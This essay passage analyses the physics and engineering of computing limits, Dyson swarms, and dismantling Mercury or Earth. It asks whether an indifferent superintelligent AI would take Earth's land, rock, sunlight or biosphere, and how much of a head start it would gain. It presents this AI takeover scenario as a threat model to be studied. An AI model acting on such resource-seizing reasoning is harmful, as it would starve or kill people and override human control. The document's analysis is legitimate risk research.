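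Keeping the record takes memory. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) points out that a calculation that needs very little memory may need exponentially more once Bennett's method makes it reversible. Later methods need less memory but take more time. Sandberg notes that correcting errors always erases information, because it turns several wrong states into one right state. A computer that deals with the unpredictable outside world can't run everything backwards either. He expects the remaining energy needs to be relatively modest.

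Reversible machines also save energy by running slowly. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg assumes that a machine running at 3% of full speed gives off a thousandth of the heat. With the same power supply, an AI could then run a thousand times as many machines, each at 3% speed, and get about 30 times as much computing. This would take a thousand times as much matter, so better engineering could make an AI want more raw material.

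### The most a kilogram could do

Physics also limits how fast a computer can run. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Under quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds). It can therefore do at most 2E/πħ operations per second, however the energy is divided among its parts. If all the mass counts as energy, E = mc² gives 9 × 10¹⁶ joules for one kilogram, and the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

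No known device could approach this. In ordinary matter, nearly all the energy is in the mass of the particles and does no computing. To use it, the machine would have to turn its whole mass into energy, and Lloyd writes that its memory would look like "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang". To correct its errors, even at a rate below one in ten billion operations, the litre-sized computer would have to take in and give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the limit further, by a factor of a thousand for parallel computing and a billion for serial computing.

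Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus and computes using the forces between nuclei and electrons. He put its limit at about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If each operation erased one bit, Landauer's limit would require about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, or 170 times the sunlight that the Earth intercepts. Unless the computer were almost perfectly reversible, energy and heat would therefore limit the machine long before it reached Lloyd's maximum speed.

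| Machine or limit | Measure | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| B200 chip | Four-bit operations per joule | About 10¹³ |
| Best possible chip of the present kind (Ho and colleagues) | Four-bit operations per joule | About 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Landauer's limit at 300 kelvin | Bit erasures per joule | About 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Server with eight B200 chips | Four-bit operations per second per kilogram | About 5 × 10¹⁴ |
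| Ordinary matter (Lloyd) | Elementary operations per second per kilogram | About 10⁴⁰ |
| All mass turned into energy (Lloyd) | Elementary operations per second per kilogram | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |

A four-bit operation consists of many elementary ones, but even if each counts as a thousand, the server is about 10³³ times slower than Lloyd's final limit. An indifferent optimizer that always gained from more computing would therefore not run out of uses for matter or energy on this planet. More efficient hardware would not make it leave the wheat field alone either. If a joule could do 500 times as much computing, the energy the AI gains from the field and the energy it uses to take the field would both become 500 times as valuable, so the result of the marginal test would not change.

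### Whether matter or energy runs out first

Servers built around the B200 draw about 100 watts per kilogram, so the 36 watts of solar electricity from a square metre of average land can run about 360 grams of these servers. The solar panel weighs around 11 kilograms, 30 times as much as the servers it powers. The rock and metal underneath weigh about a billion times as much as the panel and servers together. With present technology, energy is clearly scarcer than matter on the Earth's surface.

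This would still be true of much better machines. If chips reached the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimate but did no more computing per kilogram than they do now, the same 36 watts could run about 180 kilograms of hardware, the mass of a layer of rock seven centimetres thick. Near Landauer's limit, with about 30 erasures per four-bit operation, the same power could run around 400 tonnes, the mass of a column of rock 150 metres deep. Some of the elements in computers are much rarer than rock, so an AI might run short of these sooner. But it would have reason to want land if energy were scarce and rock if matter were scarce.

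An AI with a power source such as nuclear fusion would not need sunlight, but it would still have to get rid of heat. The Earth sheds heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. It now radiates about 240 watts per square metre, as much as it absorbs from the Sun. If machines added the same amount again, which would take about 6,000 times the world's present energy use, the temperature at which the planet radiates would have to rise by 19%, or nearly 50 °C. Chips could work in heat that people and wheat could not survive. If fusion power were plentiful, the scarce resource would be the surface from which heat escapes, which people need to stay cool.

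The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Servers that draw 100 watts per kilogram would need about two-thirds of the Earth's mass to use it all, not counting the solar collectors. If chips were 500 times as efficient but did no more computation per kilogram, the servers would need about the mass of Jupiter, which is mostly hydrogen and helium. The four rocky planets together have only about twice the Earth's mass. An AI that planned to use most of the Sun's output, and could take a planet apart, would therefore have a reason to want the Earth's rock.

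### Computronium and giant computers

Writers on advanced technology call the ideal material for such machines *computronium*, which Darling's *Matrioshka brain* describes as matter engineered at the atomic scale to process information. Nobody has made any, and although physics sets its limits, the designs for it are speculative. Sandberg cites an estimate by the engineer Eric Drexler that a memory made of carbon chains, with hydrogen or fluorine atoms marking the bits, would need about ten atoms per bit, including the parts that read it.

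Planet-sized computers, or "Jupiter brains", were an early idea for using such a material. Gravity limits their size. By Sandberg's estimate, a solid ball of diamond would begin to collapse under its own weight at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, half as large again as the Earth's. Heat is a much tighter limit, because the volume that produces heat grows faster than the surface that sheds it. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the largest radius of a ball cooled only by its own surface as

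R = 3σT⁴/P,

where σ is a constant that relates temperature to radiated heat, T is the highest temperature that the ball can stand and P is the heat produced in each cubic metre. If the ball stands 3,600 kelvin, near the melting point of the toughest materials, and produces 100 watts per cubic centimetre, as a dense processor might, the radius can't exceed 29 centimetres. At the much lower heat output of a human brain it could be two kilometres. Pumped coolant would help, but the pipes take up space and lengthen the distances that signals must travel. Sandberg concludes that planet-sized computers, if anyone ever builds them, will be reversible or will mostly store information.

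The programmer Robert Bradbury argued against Jupiter brains for a similar reason. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), he wrote that an object the size of Jupiter could not use a star's full power without melting. He was right, because its surface would have to radiate at about 18,000 kelvin, three times the temperature of the Sun's surface. In *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), he proposed instead a set of computing shells around a star, which he named after Russian nesting dolls. The design would use the star's whole output and about 10²⁶ kilograms of building material, or some 17 Earth masses. Each shell would run on the waste heat of the one inside it, so the outer shells would be colder and need more radiating material, as his post *Reversible computing & MBrains* explains. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) gives an example in which the inner layer gives off heat at 300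 kelvin, which powers a second layer at about 100.

Cold shells are attractive because erasing a bit takes less energy at a lower temperature. Halving a shell's temperature doubles the number of bits it can erase with the same power, but its surface must be 16 times as large to shed the same heat. Sandberg calculated that the ideal single shell around the Sun would run at six kelvin and have a radius of 629 light-hours. Its area would be 20 million times that of a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun, and he called the shell far too large to be practical.

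Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, found little or no advantage in nesting shells around a star, even with ideal equipment. He concluded that limited material is usually best used for a small, hot shell close to the star, where less material is needed to catch all the light. A shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need roughly the mass of the Earth. In his earlier *Dyson Spheres* (2020), enlarging a shell to raise its efficiency from 93% to 99% would take 2.4 times the mass of the Sun.

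Even a single layer would still do an enormous amount of computing. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) estimates that a structure capturing 90% of the Sun's output and running at about 290 kelvin could perform at most roughly 10⁴⁷ bit operations per second. The estimate's assumptions about the energy supply and the energy needed to erase a bit rest on well-established physics. No one knows whether the structure could be built, or whether machines could come anywhere near the limit.

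### The body as ore

Lloyd's limit depends only on mass, so under it a person's atoms could do no more computation than an equal mass of gravel. In practice, an engineer needs particular elements, and the table below compares their amounts in a 70-kilogram adult with the richest ordinary sources.

| Element | In a 70 kg body | Ordinary source |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 43 kg | Nearly half the weight of the Earth's crust |
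| Carbon | 16 kg | Coal, often more than 60% carbon; limestone, 12% |
| Hydrogen | 7 kg | Water, 11% |
| Nitrogen | 1.8 kg | Air, three-quarters |
| Calcium | 1 kg | Limestone, 40% |
| Phosphorus | 0.8 kg | Phosphate rock, about 13% |
| Iron | 4 g | Good ore, around 60% |
| Silicon | 1 g | The Earth's crust, 28% |
| Copper | 0.07 g | Ore, often under 1% |

Chips consist mostly of silicon, and the servers around them are largely steel, aluminium and copper. The human body contains almost none of these. Ordinary rock is dozens of times richer in copper than a person is, and mines produce as much copper every ten minutes as all living people contain. A cube of rock 20 metres on a side holds as much silicon as all of humanity.

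Bodies would make better ore for the carbon-based machines that Drexler and others imagine. A body is about one-fifth carbon, with hydrogen and nitrogen already attached. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, an essay from the early 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec guessed that 10¹⁸ bits could hold a simulated person and their immediate surroundings. At ten atoms per bit, the 16 kilograms of carbon in one body could then store about 80 million such people. But the same mass of carbon from coal could store just as many, and coal mines produce as much carbon in roughly a week as all living people contain.

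An AI would need less energy to get pure carbon from a body than from air or limestone. Making pure carbon from carbon dioxide takes about 33 million joules per kilogram, so starting with the 16 kilograms in a body would save about 500 million joules. But this is largely the same energy that the AI would get by burning the body, so it could benefit only once, by using the carbon either as fuel or as building material. Coal, oil and discarded plastic offer the same advantage in far larger quantities.

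Phosphorus is probably the element most worth extracting from human bodies. It is about ten times as concentrated in the body as in average rock, and farms depend on it. But all living people together contain only about as much phosphorus as the world's phosphate mines produce in two months, and computers need only traces of it. An AI that could fuse ordinary hydrogen might get millions of times more energy from a body than by burning it, but it could get the same amount of hydrogen from 63 kilograms of seawater.

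### Taking matter apart atom by atom

Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter assumed molecular nanotechnology, which Drexler had proposed in the 1980s. Drexler imagined *assemblers*, tiny devices that would build almost any stable structure by precisely positioning reactive molecules. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such devices could not work because a chemical reaction involves several neighbouring atoms at once, and the "fingers" needed to control them all would not fit in the space. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers.

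Drexler replied in 2003 that his proposal did not involve fingers that held every atom. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, already position molecules accurately enough to make them react. Smalley answered that these work in water and so could not make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler's designs would work in a vacuum without enzymes, and Smalley asked what chemistry would replace them. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council found that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such systems might eventually reach.

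Later experiments proved parts of the idea but did not settle the dispute. In 2003 a Japanese team used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put them back by mechanical force alone. In 2017 chemists at the University of Manchester made a molecule with a movable arm that could build any one of four products, depending on the instructions they gave it. Both results show that machines can control reactions by position, but neither device can copy itself or comes near an industrial process.

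Taking a human body apart atom by atom would also be difficult. A microscope tip can lift an atom from a clean crystal in a vacuum, but a body is warm, wet and disordered, and contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. Splitting an adult body into separate atoms would take roughly 3.5 billion joules, about six times what its fat and protein release when burned. An AI could recover much of this energy when the atoms formed new bonds, but only if its machines wasted very little. The literal argument that an AI would use people for their atoms is therefore doubtful, even for an AI that has solved the engineering.

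But an AI would not need such machines to break down a body. Fire turns tissue into water, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and ash, and bacteria do much the same more slowly. If an AI wanted the elements, ordinary chemical plants could separate them.

The threat to habitat also doesn't depend on who was right about assemblers. Taking land and sunlight requires solar panels, excavators and a way to remove the people living there. Solar panels usually generate as much energy as was used to make them within a year or two, and companies already install them on former farmland. Without assemblers, an AI would have to build its factories from steel and silicon, so it would probably expand more slowly than in Yudkowsky's scenario. It would also depend for longer on the mines, power stations and flat, well-connected land that people use now.

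## Engineering models of taking planets apart

Factories built from steel and silicon could still capture most of the Sun's light if they used their output to build more factories. Engineers and physicists have modelled how this might happen, usually to study space settlement or the search for alien civilisations. Their models give the best available estimates of which planet a fast-growing industry would take apart first and how long the Earth would keep its sunlight.

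Most of these models descend from the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1960 suggestion that an advanced civilisation might break up a planet the size of Jupiter and surround its star with the material to catch the light. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) describes Dyson's idea as a hollow sphere two to three metres thick. Some early readers pictured a solid shell, which would drift into the star. Dyson soon replied that he meant many separate objects in orbit, as *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) recounts. Writers now call this a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of collectors around the Sun that captures much or all of its light. Its builders could begin with a few collectors and use the power from those to make more, and the swarm would survive the loss of some of them.

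Nobody has found a Dyson swarm. Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, looked for their infrared glow in a satellite catalogue of 250,000 sources and found a handful of ambiguous candidates. This is weak evidence about whether a swarm is possible, since there may be no other civilisation near enough to have built one.

### Mining Mercury

The best-known timetable comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They wanted to show that a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies. To power the launches, they proposed taking Mercury apart and turning it into mirrors that would orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance. The mirrors would concentrate sunlight on heat engines or solar cells, which would beam power back to the planet to lift more material.

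Mercury has several advantages for this purpose. A square metre there receives about 9,100 watts of sunlight, nearly seven times as much as at the Earth's distance. The planet has weak gravity and almost no air to slow a launch, and about 70% of it is metal. Armstrong and Sandberg made five assumptions:

1. A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches the machines on Mercury as useful power.
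2. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface.
3. A tenth of the power throws material into space, and the rest goes into refining it or is lost.
4. It takes five years to turn the material into collectors and move them into place.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

The first square kilometre of panels would supply about 3 billion watts. A tenth of that could lift about 34 kilograms of material a second, or more than 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that material, made into sheets weighing 3.9 kilograms per square metre, would cover nearly 700 square kilometres. Collectors surrounding the Sun at Mercury's distance would need a total area of about 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres. If the area grew almost 700-fold every five years, six rounds would be more than enough. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own calculation, dismantling Mercury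 takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

The collectors' area grows 700-fold in each five-year cycle. That is more than nine doublings, or about one every six months. Growing from one square kilometre to a complete swarm takes about 55 doublings, so mistaking the five-year cycle for the doubling time would give a project length of about 275 years.

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, which means designing things that nobody can build yet but that known physics allows. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that nature does and to automate any task that anyone can perform. These are large assumptions, though a superintelligence would be better placed than people to make them true. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, defends the method in *The missing half of AI futurism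 debates* (2026) with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples and that the method's failures might look much worse. The method is better at showing whether a project is possible than at predicting when it would happen.

Several details would probably slow the plan. Most of Mercury's iron is in its core, and the crust is only about 1% iron, according to Smith. The first collectors might therefore have to be made of aluminium or magnesium. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge this problem and the difficulty of cooling the core as miners reach it.

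Armstrong and Sandberg's energy budget also leaves out the energy needed to spread the collectors around the Sun. Material that escapes from Mercury stays in roughly Mercury's orbit. To send a collector over the Sun's poles, a launcher would have to change the collector's velocity by about 67 kilometres per second, which takes some 250 times as much energy per kilogram as escaping from the planet. Sunlight could change the orbit without a launcher, since it pushes gently on any mirror, and Carrigan suggests solar sails for steering a swarm. But the sheets in the budget are equivalent to iron half a millimetre thick, and sunlight would take more than a century to move anything that heavy into a polar orbit. A film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which Armstrong and Sandberg think is the more likely design, could get there in a year or two.

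### The cost of lifting a planet

The energy needed to lift one kilogram from a planet's surface out of its gravity is GM/R, where G is the gravitational constant, M is the planet's mass and R is its radius. For the Earth this is 63 million joules.

Taking a whole planet apart costs less per kilogram than that. As miners remove the outer layers, the planet shrinks and its gravity weakens, so each later kilogram is easier to lift. If the planet is equally dense throughout, the average cost is three-fifths of the cost at the original surface, which gives

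U = 3GM²/5R.

U is the planet's *gravitational binding energy*. For Mercury it is 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, the Sun's total output for about 80 minutes. The Earth is 18 times as heavy, and each kilogram takes seven times as much energy to lift, so taking it apart would need about a week of the Sun's output. The Earth's actual binding energy is about a tenth higher than the formula gives, because its core is denser than the rock above it.

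| Body | Mass in kilograms | Energy to lift 1 kg to escape | Energy to take the whole body apart, as time of the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.13 MJ | A fifth of a second |
| The Moon | 7.3 × 10²² | 2.8 MJ | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ | 9 MJ | 80 minutes |
| Mars | 6.4 × 10²³ | 13 MJ | 3.5 hours |
| Venus | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 54 MJ | 5 days |
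| Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 63 MJ | A week |
| Jupiter | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 1,800 MJ | 170 years |

The numbers in the last column are minimums because they leave out mining, refining and all losses, which use up nine-tenths of the power in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan.

An AI that took the easiest material first would mine asteroids, the Moon and Mercury before the Earth. But under the marginal test, the Earth's gravity would not protect it for long. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, a solar collector made from Mercury's material gathers as much energy as was used to lift and refine that material in less than three days. A collector made from the Earth's rock and placed at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take about four months, and could then run for years. Since a swarm of collectors could cover the Sun without using any of the Earth's material, an AI would have more reason to use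 the Earth's rock for computers or radiators than for collectors.

Smith also rejects the Earth as a source partly because he calculates that collectors one centimetre thick, with enough area to match the world's energy use in 2019, would take 2.9 metres off the height of all land. But his own figures give a volume of 135 million cubic metres, equal to a cube of rock about 500 metres on a side. Spread over all land, that is a layer only about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The Earth has plenty of material for collectors at that scale, and the better arguments for mining elsewhere are the difficulty of lifting the material and the heat.

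### Heat as the limit

Towards the end of Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, the collectors would be sending a large part of the Sun's output to Mercury. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an essay that otherwise admires their paper, calculates that if all the Sun's power reached Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000 kelvin, and Mercury's rock and iron at around 2,000. No launch equipment could survive there, and refrigerators would not help, because their hot side would melt too.

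The planet can therefore receive only as much power as its surface can shed at a temperature the machines can withstand. The essay generously assumes that lifting uses as much energy as the machines waste. On that assumption, the time needed to remove the entire planet depends on the surface temperature as follows.

| Surface temperature | Heat that Mercury can radiate | Time to take Mercury apart |
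|---|---|---|
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10²¹ watts | About 50 years |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10²⁰ watts | About 170 years |
| 2,000 K | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ watts | About 840 years |
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ watts | About 13,000 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg assume a much lower efficiency. If only a tenth of the power went into lifting material and the rest became heat on the planet, these times would be nine times as long. A shorter doubling time would bring the industry to the heat limit sooner, but would not reduce the time needed after that.

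The essay considers ways around the problem, including barges of tungsten floating on lava and satellites that scoop up material thrown a few hundred metres up. Storing the heat inside the planet would work only briefly, since the Sun's full output would melt all of Mercury within hours. Its most promising suggestion is to use less material. Armstrong and Sandberg divided half of Mercury's mass by the area to be covered, so the half-millimetre thickness came from the size of the planet, and they called it "ample".

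Film a thousandth of a millimetre thick would need only about a thousandth of Mercury's mass. If struts and power equipment raised the total tenfold, the builders would have to lift 1% of the planet. With a heat limit set at 2,000 kelvin, they could finish in about 14 years at the essay's efficiency, or about 125 years at Armstrong and Sandberg's. Using asteroids would also ease the heat problem, because they are scattered and cold and shed heat easily. The whole asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, seven times what the bare film would need, but sunlight there is about 50 times weaker than at Mercury. Heat is therefore a serious objection to removing Mercury in 31 years, but a much weaker one to building a thin swarm within a human lifetime.

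The same calculation for the Earth shows that if an AI wanted the planet's rock, people would die from the heat of the work. Even with its surface at 2,000 kelvin, the Earth would take about 15,000 years to dismantle. A slower operation might lift 1,000 billion tonnes of rock a year, about the weight of everything that people have built. If it wasted as much energy as it used for lifting, it would heat the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, causing roughly 3 °C of warming. At that rate, the Earth would last six billion years. An AI in any hurry would make the surface uninhabitable while nearly all of the planet was still there.

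### Why the timetables differ

Carrigan expected construction to take much longer than a thousand years. He pointed out that the Great Wall of China took 2,500 years to build and that cathedrals and forts took centuries, but his stronger argument is about energy. Like Dyson, he assumed a sphere with the mass of Jupiter, and Dyson had estimated that taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would need the Sun's entire output for 800 years. (This figure is higher than the one in the table above because it covers more than lifting the material.) The builders would also have little power until they had built a good part of the sphere, which Carrigan calls a bootstrap problem.

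Carrigan's doubt is reasonable for Jupiter but not for Mercury. Dyson's energy figure for Jupiter is about five million times Mercury's binding energy, and a civilisation that only wanted energy would have no use for a sphere metres thick. Carrigan himself raises the possibility of a swarm made mainly of thin silicon chips, solar panels or carbon nanotubes. Such a swarm would still have to be bootstrapped, but Armstrong and Sandberg solve that problem with exponential growth. If the first panels can supply the energy to build hundreds more, starting small adds only a few extra doublings.

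Smith proposes a much smaller swarm, sized to match the world's energy use in 2019. It would consist of 5.5 billion satellites, built on Mars and launched into orbit around it by electromagnetic accelerators. He thought construction could start by 2040 and that within fifty years the satellites would supply 18.35 terawatts, about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. He preferred Mars to Mercury mainly because his plan involves sending people and cargo from Earth. A spacecraft must change its speed by 12.6 kilometres per second to enter orbit around Mercury but only 2.8 for Mars, and Mars has milder temperatures and a crust that is 14% iron. For an AI that sent one small automated factory and made the rest on site, ease of travel would matter less and sunlight, which is 23 times stronger at Mercury, would matter more.

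*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) is mainly about growth. It describes a factory that would mine local rock, smelt it, shape the metal into machines and add these machines to itself. After about 50 doublings, the factory would produce 3 × 10²⁴ watts, a little under 1% of the Sun's output. The cost of starting depends on the *seed mass*, the mass of the smallest factory that can make everything it needs to grow. Shubov thinks a factory that doubles in under a year could become a large colony within two decades.

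He is much more doubtful about a factory that needs no people. Nobody has built one, although NASA had a design for a self-copying lunar factory in 1980. He writes that building the first might take trillions of experts and happen only after people have settled the Solar System. He therefore proposes a *guided* factory, run by astronauts or by operators on Earth, which would import its most complicated parts. He guesses that designing just the part of it that shapes and assembles machines might take hundreds of thousands of years of expert work. A superintelligence might do that much thinking quickly, but it would still have to test whether furnaces and bearings last on Mercury, and nobody knows how many tests it would need.

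Published doubling times range from weeks to centuries. Robert Freitas's 1980 design for a self-copying starship, which Armstrong and Sandberg cite as an extremely cautious example, would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathers its fusion fuel slowly. A factory on Mercury would avoid that delay by running on sunlight. Epoch AI cites work by Damon Binder on a minimal solar power system, built with abundant robot labour, that might double in weeks. Fifty-five doublings of three weeks each would take a little over three years. Epoch AI knows of no other public engineering estimate with explicit assumptions about advanced AI. It argues that people who forecast Dyson swarms within a few years have thought hard about how capable the AIs will be but hardly at all about how difficult the swarm would be to build.

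*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) accepts that a swarm made from Mercury could be built in decades, but it takes this timetable largely from the feedback argument and does not test it independently. It places the collectors at ten times the Sun's radius, close enough that a half-millimetre sheet around the whole Sun would have less than 1% of Mercury's mass. The paper is more sceptical about keeping a swarm running. Without constant steering, a collision could scatter debris that causes further collisions, and asteroids would also damage the swarm.

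Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, shows how much the choice of collector matters. He considers silicon solar cells, which lose efficiency when hot, and places them 2.13 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. At that distance, 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon would capture only 4% of the Sun's power. This mass is nearly 80% of what Armstrong and Sandberg allotted for mirrors close to the Sun that would collect all of its light.

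Estimates of how long it would take to dismantle a planet range from a few years to thousands, mainly because the models assume different values for how much mass the collectors need, how quickly the industry doubles, and how much heat the mined body can shed. Only the doubling time depends mostly on the builder's capability. A superintelligence would face the same heat limit as any other builder, although it could choose a thinner swarm.

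### Earth's sunlight

Mining Mercury first would leave the Earth's rock untouched for a time, but solar collectors at Mercury's orbit would still block some of the Earth's sunlight, because that orbit lies inside the Earth's. The fraction of sunlight lost would roughly equal the fraction of the sphere around the Sun that the collectors cover.

Because the swarm would grow exponentially, people would notice almost none of this loss for about the first 27 years of the 31-year timetable. Three years before the end, the swarm would block only a few percent of the light, though that is already enough to cool the climate. A year before the end, it would block roughly a third. Most of the dimming would therefore come in the last two years, too late for anyone to start growing food some other way on a large scale.

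If the collectors' area doubled only every five years, the dimming would be more gradual, taking about 20 years to go from 95% of normal sunlight to darkness. The heat limit would slow it further if the builders used thick collectors.

A completed swarm would leave the Earth without visible light, so plants and plankton could not grow, and almost everyone would starve whatever the temperature. The Earth might cool less than people often suppose, because the swarm would radiate its waste heat as infrared light, which cannot drive photosynthesis in crops but would still warm the planet. If two-thirds of the Sun's energy reached the Earth as infrared, and the planet absorbed the same share of it as it now does of sunlight, its radiating temperature would fall by about 25 °C. The land would cool within months, while the deep oceans would take centuries.

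The builders of a swarm could avoid all of this. They could keep collectors out of a narrow band around the plane of the Earth's orbit, which would give up less than 1% of the Sun's light, or move collectors aside as the Earth passed behind them. They would also have to keep the gap open, since dead collectors might drift into it. An indifferent optimizer would have no reason to do this extra work.

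The swarm could also be built outside the Earth's orbit, and Peters concludes that only a sphere of that size could let life on Earth continue. It would still send heat back towards the planet, and a complete sphere would require a way to control the Earth's temperature. His 4% version would leave the Earth its daylight and warm it by less than 3 °C. But it would need about four times as much silicon as Mercury is likely to contain, assuming that silicate rock makes up 30% of the planet and is about 29% silicon, like the crust. An AI would have to mine a larger planet as well, or find a way to make much thinner cells.

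## Estimates of what a head start from Earth is worth

An AI that planned to build its swarm from Mercury could still use the Earth's energy and factories to start sooner. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us* that burning the biosphere would speed up the AI's thinking, its engineering or its space probes, and that it could therefore reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range. The value of this head start depends on how fast the AI's industry grows and on how much the AI would lose by starting later.

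### The growth formula

Suppose that an industrial base of size R grows at a steady rate g, so that after a time t its size is Re^(gt). If the AI adds an extra stock D at the start, the size after the same time is (R + D)e^(gt). The industry then reaches every later size earlier by

ln(1 + D/R)/g.

A stock as large as the base brings everything forward by one doubling time, and a stock a tenth as large does so by about a seventh of a doubling time.

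The head start from a store of energy depends on how much industry the energy could build. If energy is the only limit on growth, an industry that runs on power P and grows at rate g can turn a store of energy E into extra capacity of gE, so D/R is gE/P. When this fraction is small, the head start is about E/P, the time the industry would take to produce that much energy itself.

Earth's living things contain about 19,000 exajoules of energy. An industry running on 1% of the sunlight that Earth intercepts, nearly 90 times the world's present energy use, would collect that much in a little over four months. If that industry doubled every year, burning the whole biosphere would give it a head start of slightly less than four months. An industry that used the Sun's full output would collect the same energy in about a twenty-thousandth of a second. The AI's incentive to burn the biosphere for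 energy is therefore strongest while its industry is small.

Faster growth makes the head start shorter. If the industry running on 1% of the sunlight doubled every month instead of every year, the same energy would bring its growth forward by only two months. If it doubled every ten days, the same energy would bring its growth forward by about one month.

We can also apply the formula to land. Crops and pasture cover about a third of the Earth's ice-free land. If an AI had already covered the rest with solar panels, and farmland gets about as much sunlight as other land, taking the farms too would put it 0.6 of a doubling time ahead. That is about seven months for an industry that doubles every year and 18 days for one that doubles every month. Existing industry could be worth much more to an AI that was starting small. If its own factories had a thousandth of the world's industrial capacity,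 taking over the rest would save it about ten doublings.

### How fast a robot-run industry could double

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates how fast an economy could grow if AI could do all the work that people do. Damon Binder, whose solar power design Epoch AI cited, works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. In his calculation, he replaced every worker with robots and computers, added these to the goods that industries must produce, and found the fastest possible growth if the economy reinvested its output.

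Such an economy would double about once a year, with no new technology beyond the automation itself. Today's economy grows far more slowly because new machines are of little use without people to run them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If factories could make workers, the economy could reinvest much more of its output. Binder finds that it would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half.

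His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a range of estimates under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| US production methods of 2017, with construction delays and costlier mining and energy | 9 months to 1.2 years |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 1.2 to 2.2 years |
| Known methods, chosen again to suit cheap robot labour and fast growth | 4 to 8 months |
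| A new solar power system designed to copy itself quickly (energy supply only) | 10 days to a month |

The cost of the robots matters little. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, an economy whose plants ran around the clock would double in about a year and a half, before allowing for delays and costlier mining. His result is close to that of Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who studied the same question in 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation.

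*The AI Industrial Explosion* reaches its four-to-eight-month estimate partly by removing things that exist only for human workers, such as offices and payroll departments. It also assumes cheaper machines that wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, because the economy will be a billion times larger by the time the machine wears out. One commenter, an engineer, reached a doubling time of about five weeks by assuming machines a fifth of the normal size, since many industrial processes run faster at smaller scale. Binder's estimates don't include that effect.

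Binder's fastest estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* is that a solar power system with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines could generate as much energy as went into it in about ten days. This assumes panels designed to last one year instead of the usual 25, which saves most of the material. Building the factories and moving materials adds time. The design also needs a type of solar cell that companies do not yet make at scale, and it would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine after a few doublings of the world's energy supply, though there may be substitutes. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips, which need long supply chains, might keep the whole economy from growing this fast.

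Free energy alone would speed up an industry less than the growth formula implies. In Binder's tables, an economy that makes the cuts described above and uses today's energy sources could grow at a rate of at most 1.15 a year. Free energy would raise this limit to about 1.5, at which point machine tools and steel would become the bottleneck. An industry of today's size that had the biosphere's energy for free would use it up in about two and a half years and end up roughly nine months ahead. The formula gives three years because it leaves out the time the AI would need to turn the energy into factories. Even nine months is probably too high, because it leaves out the effort of harvesting forests and the time the AI would need to build power stations afterwards.

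The current economy also has very few robots. Binder estimates that production as a whole would take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* gives an average doubling time of about three years for all robot production. Production of humanoid robots doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025 but reached only about 16,000 a year. The supply of precision gears currently limits it to about 500,000 a year, though Epoch AI expects that limit to rise.

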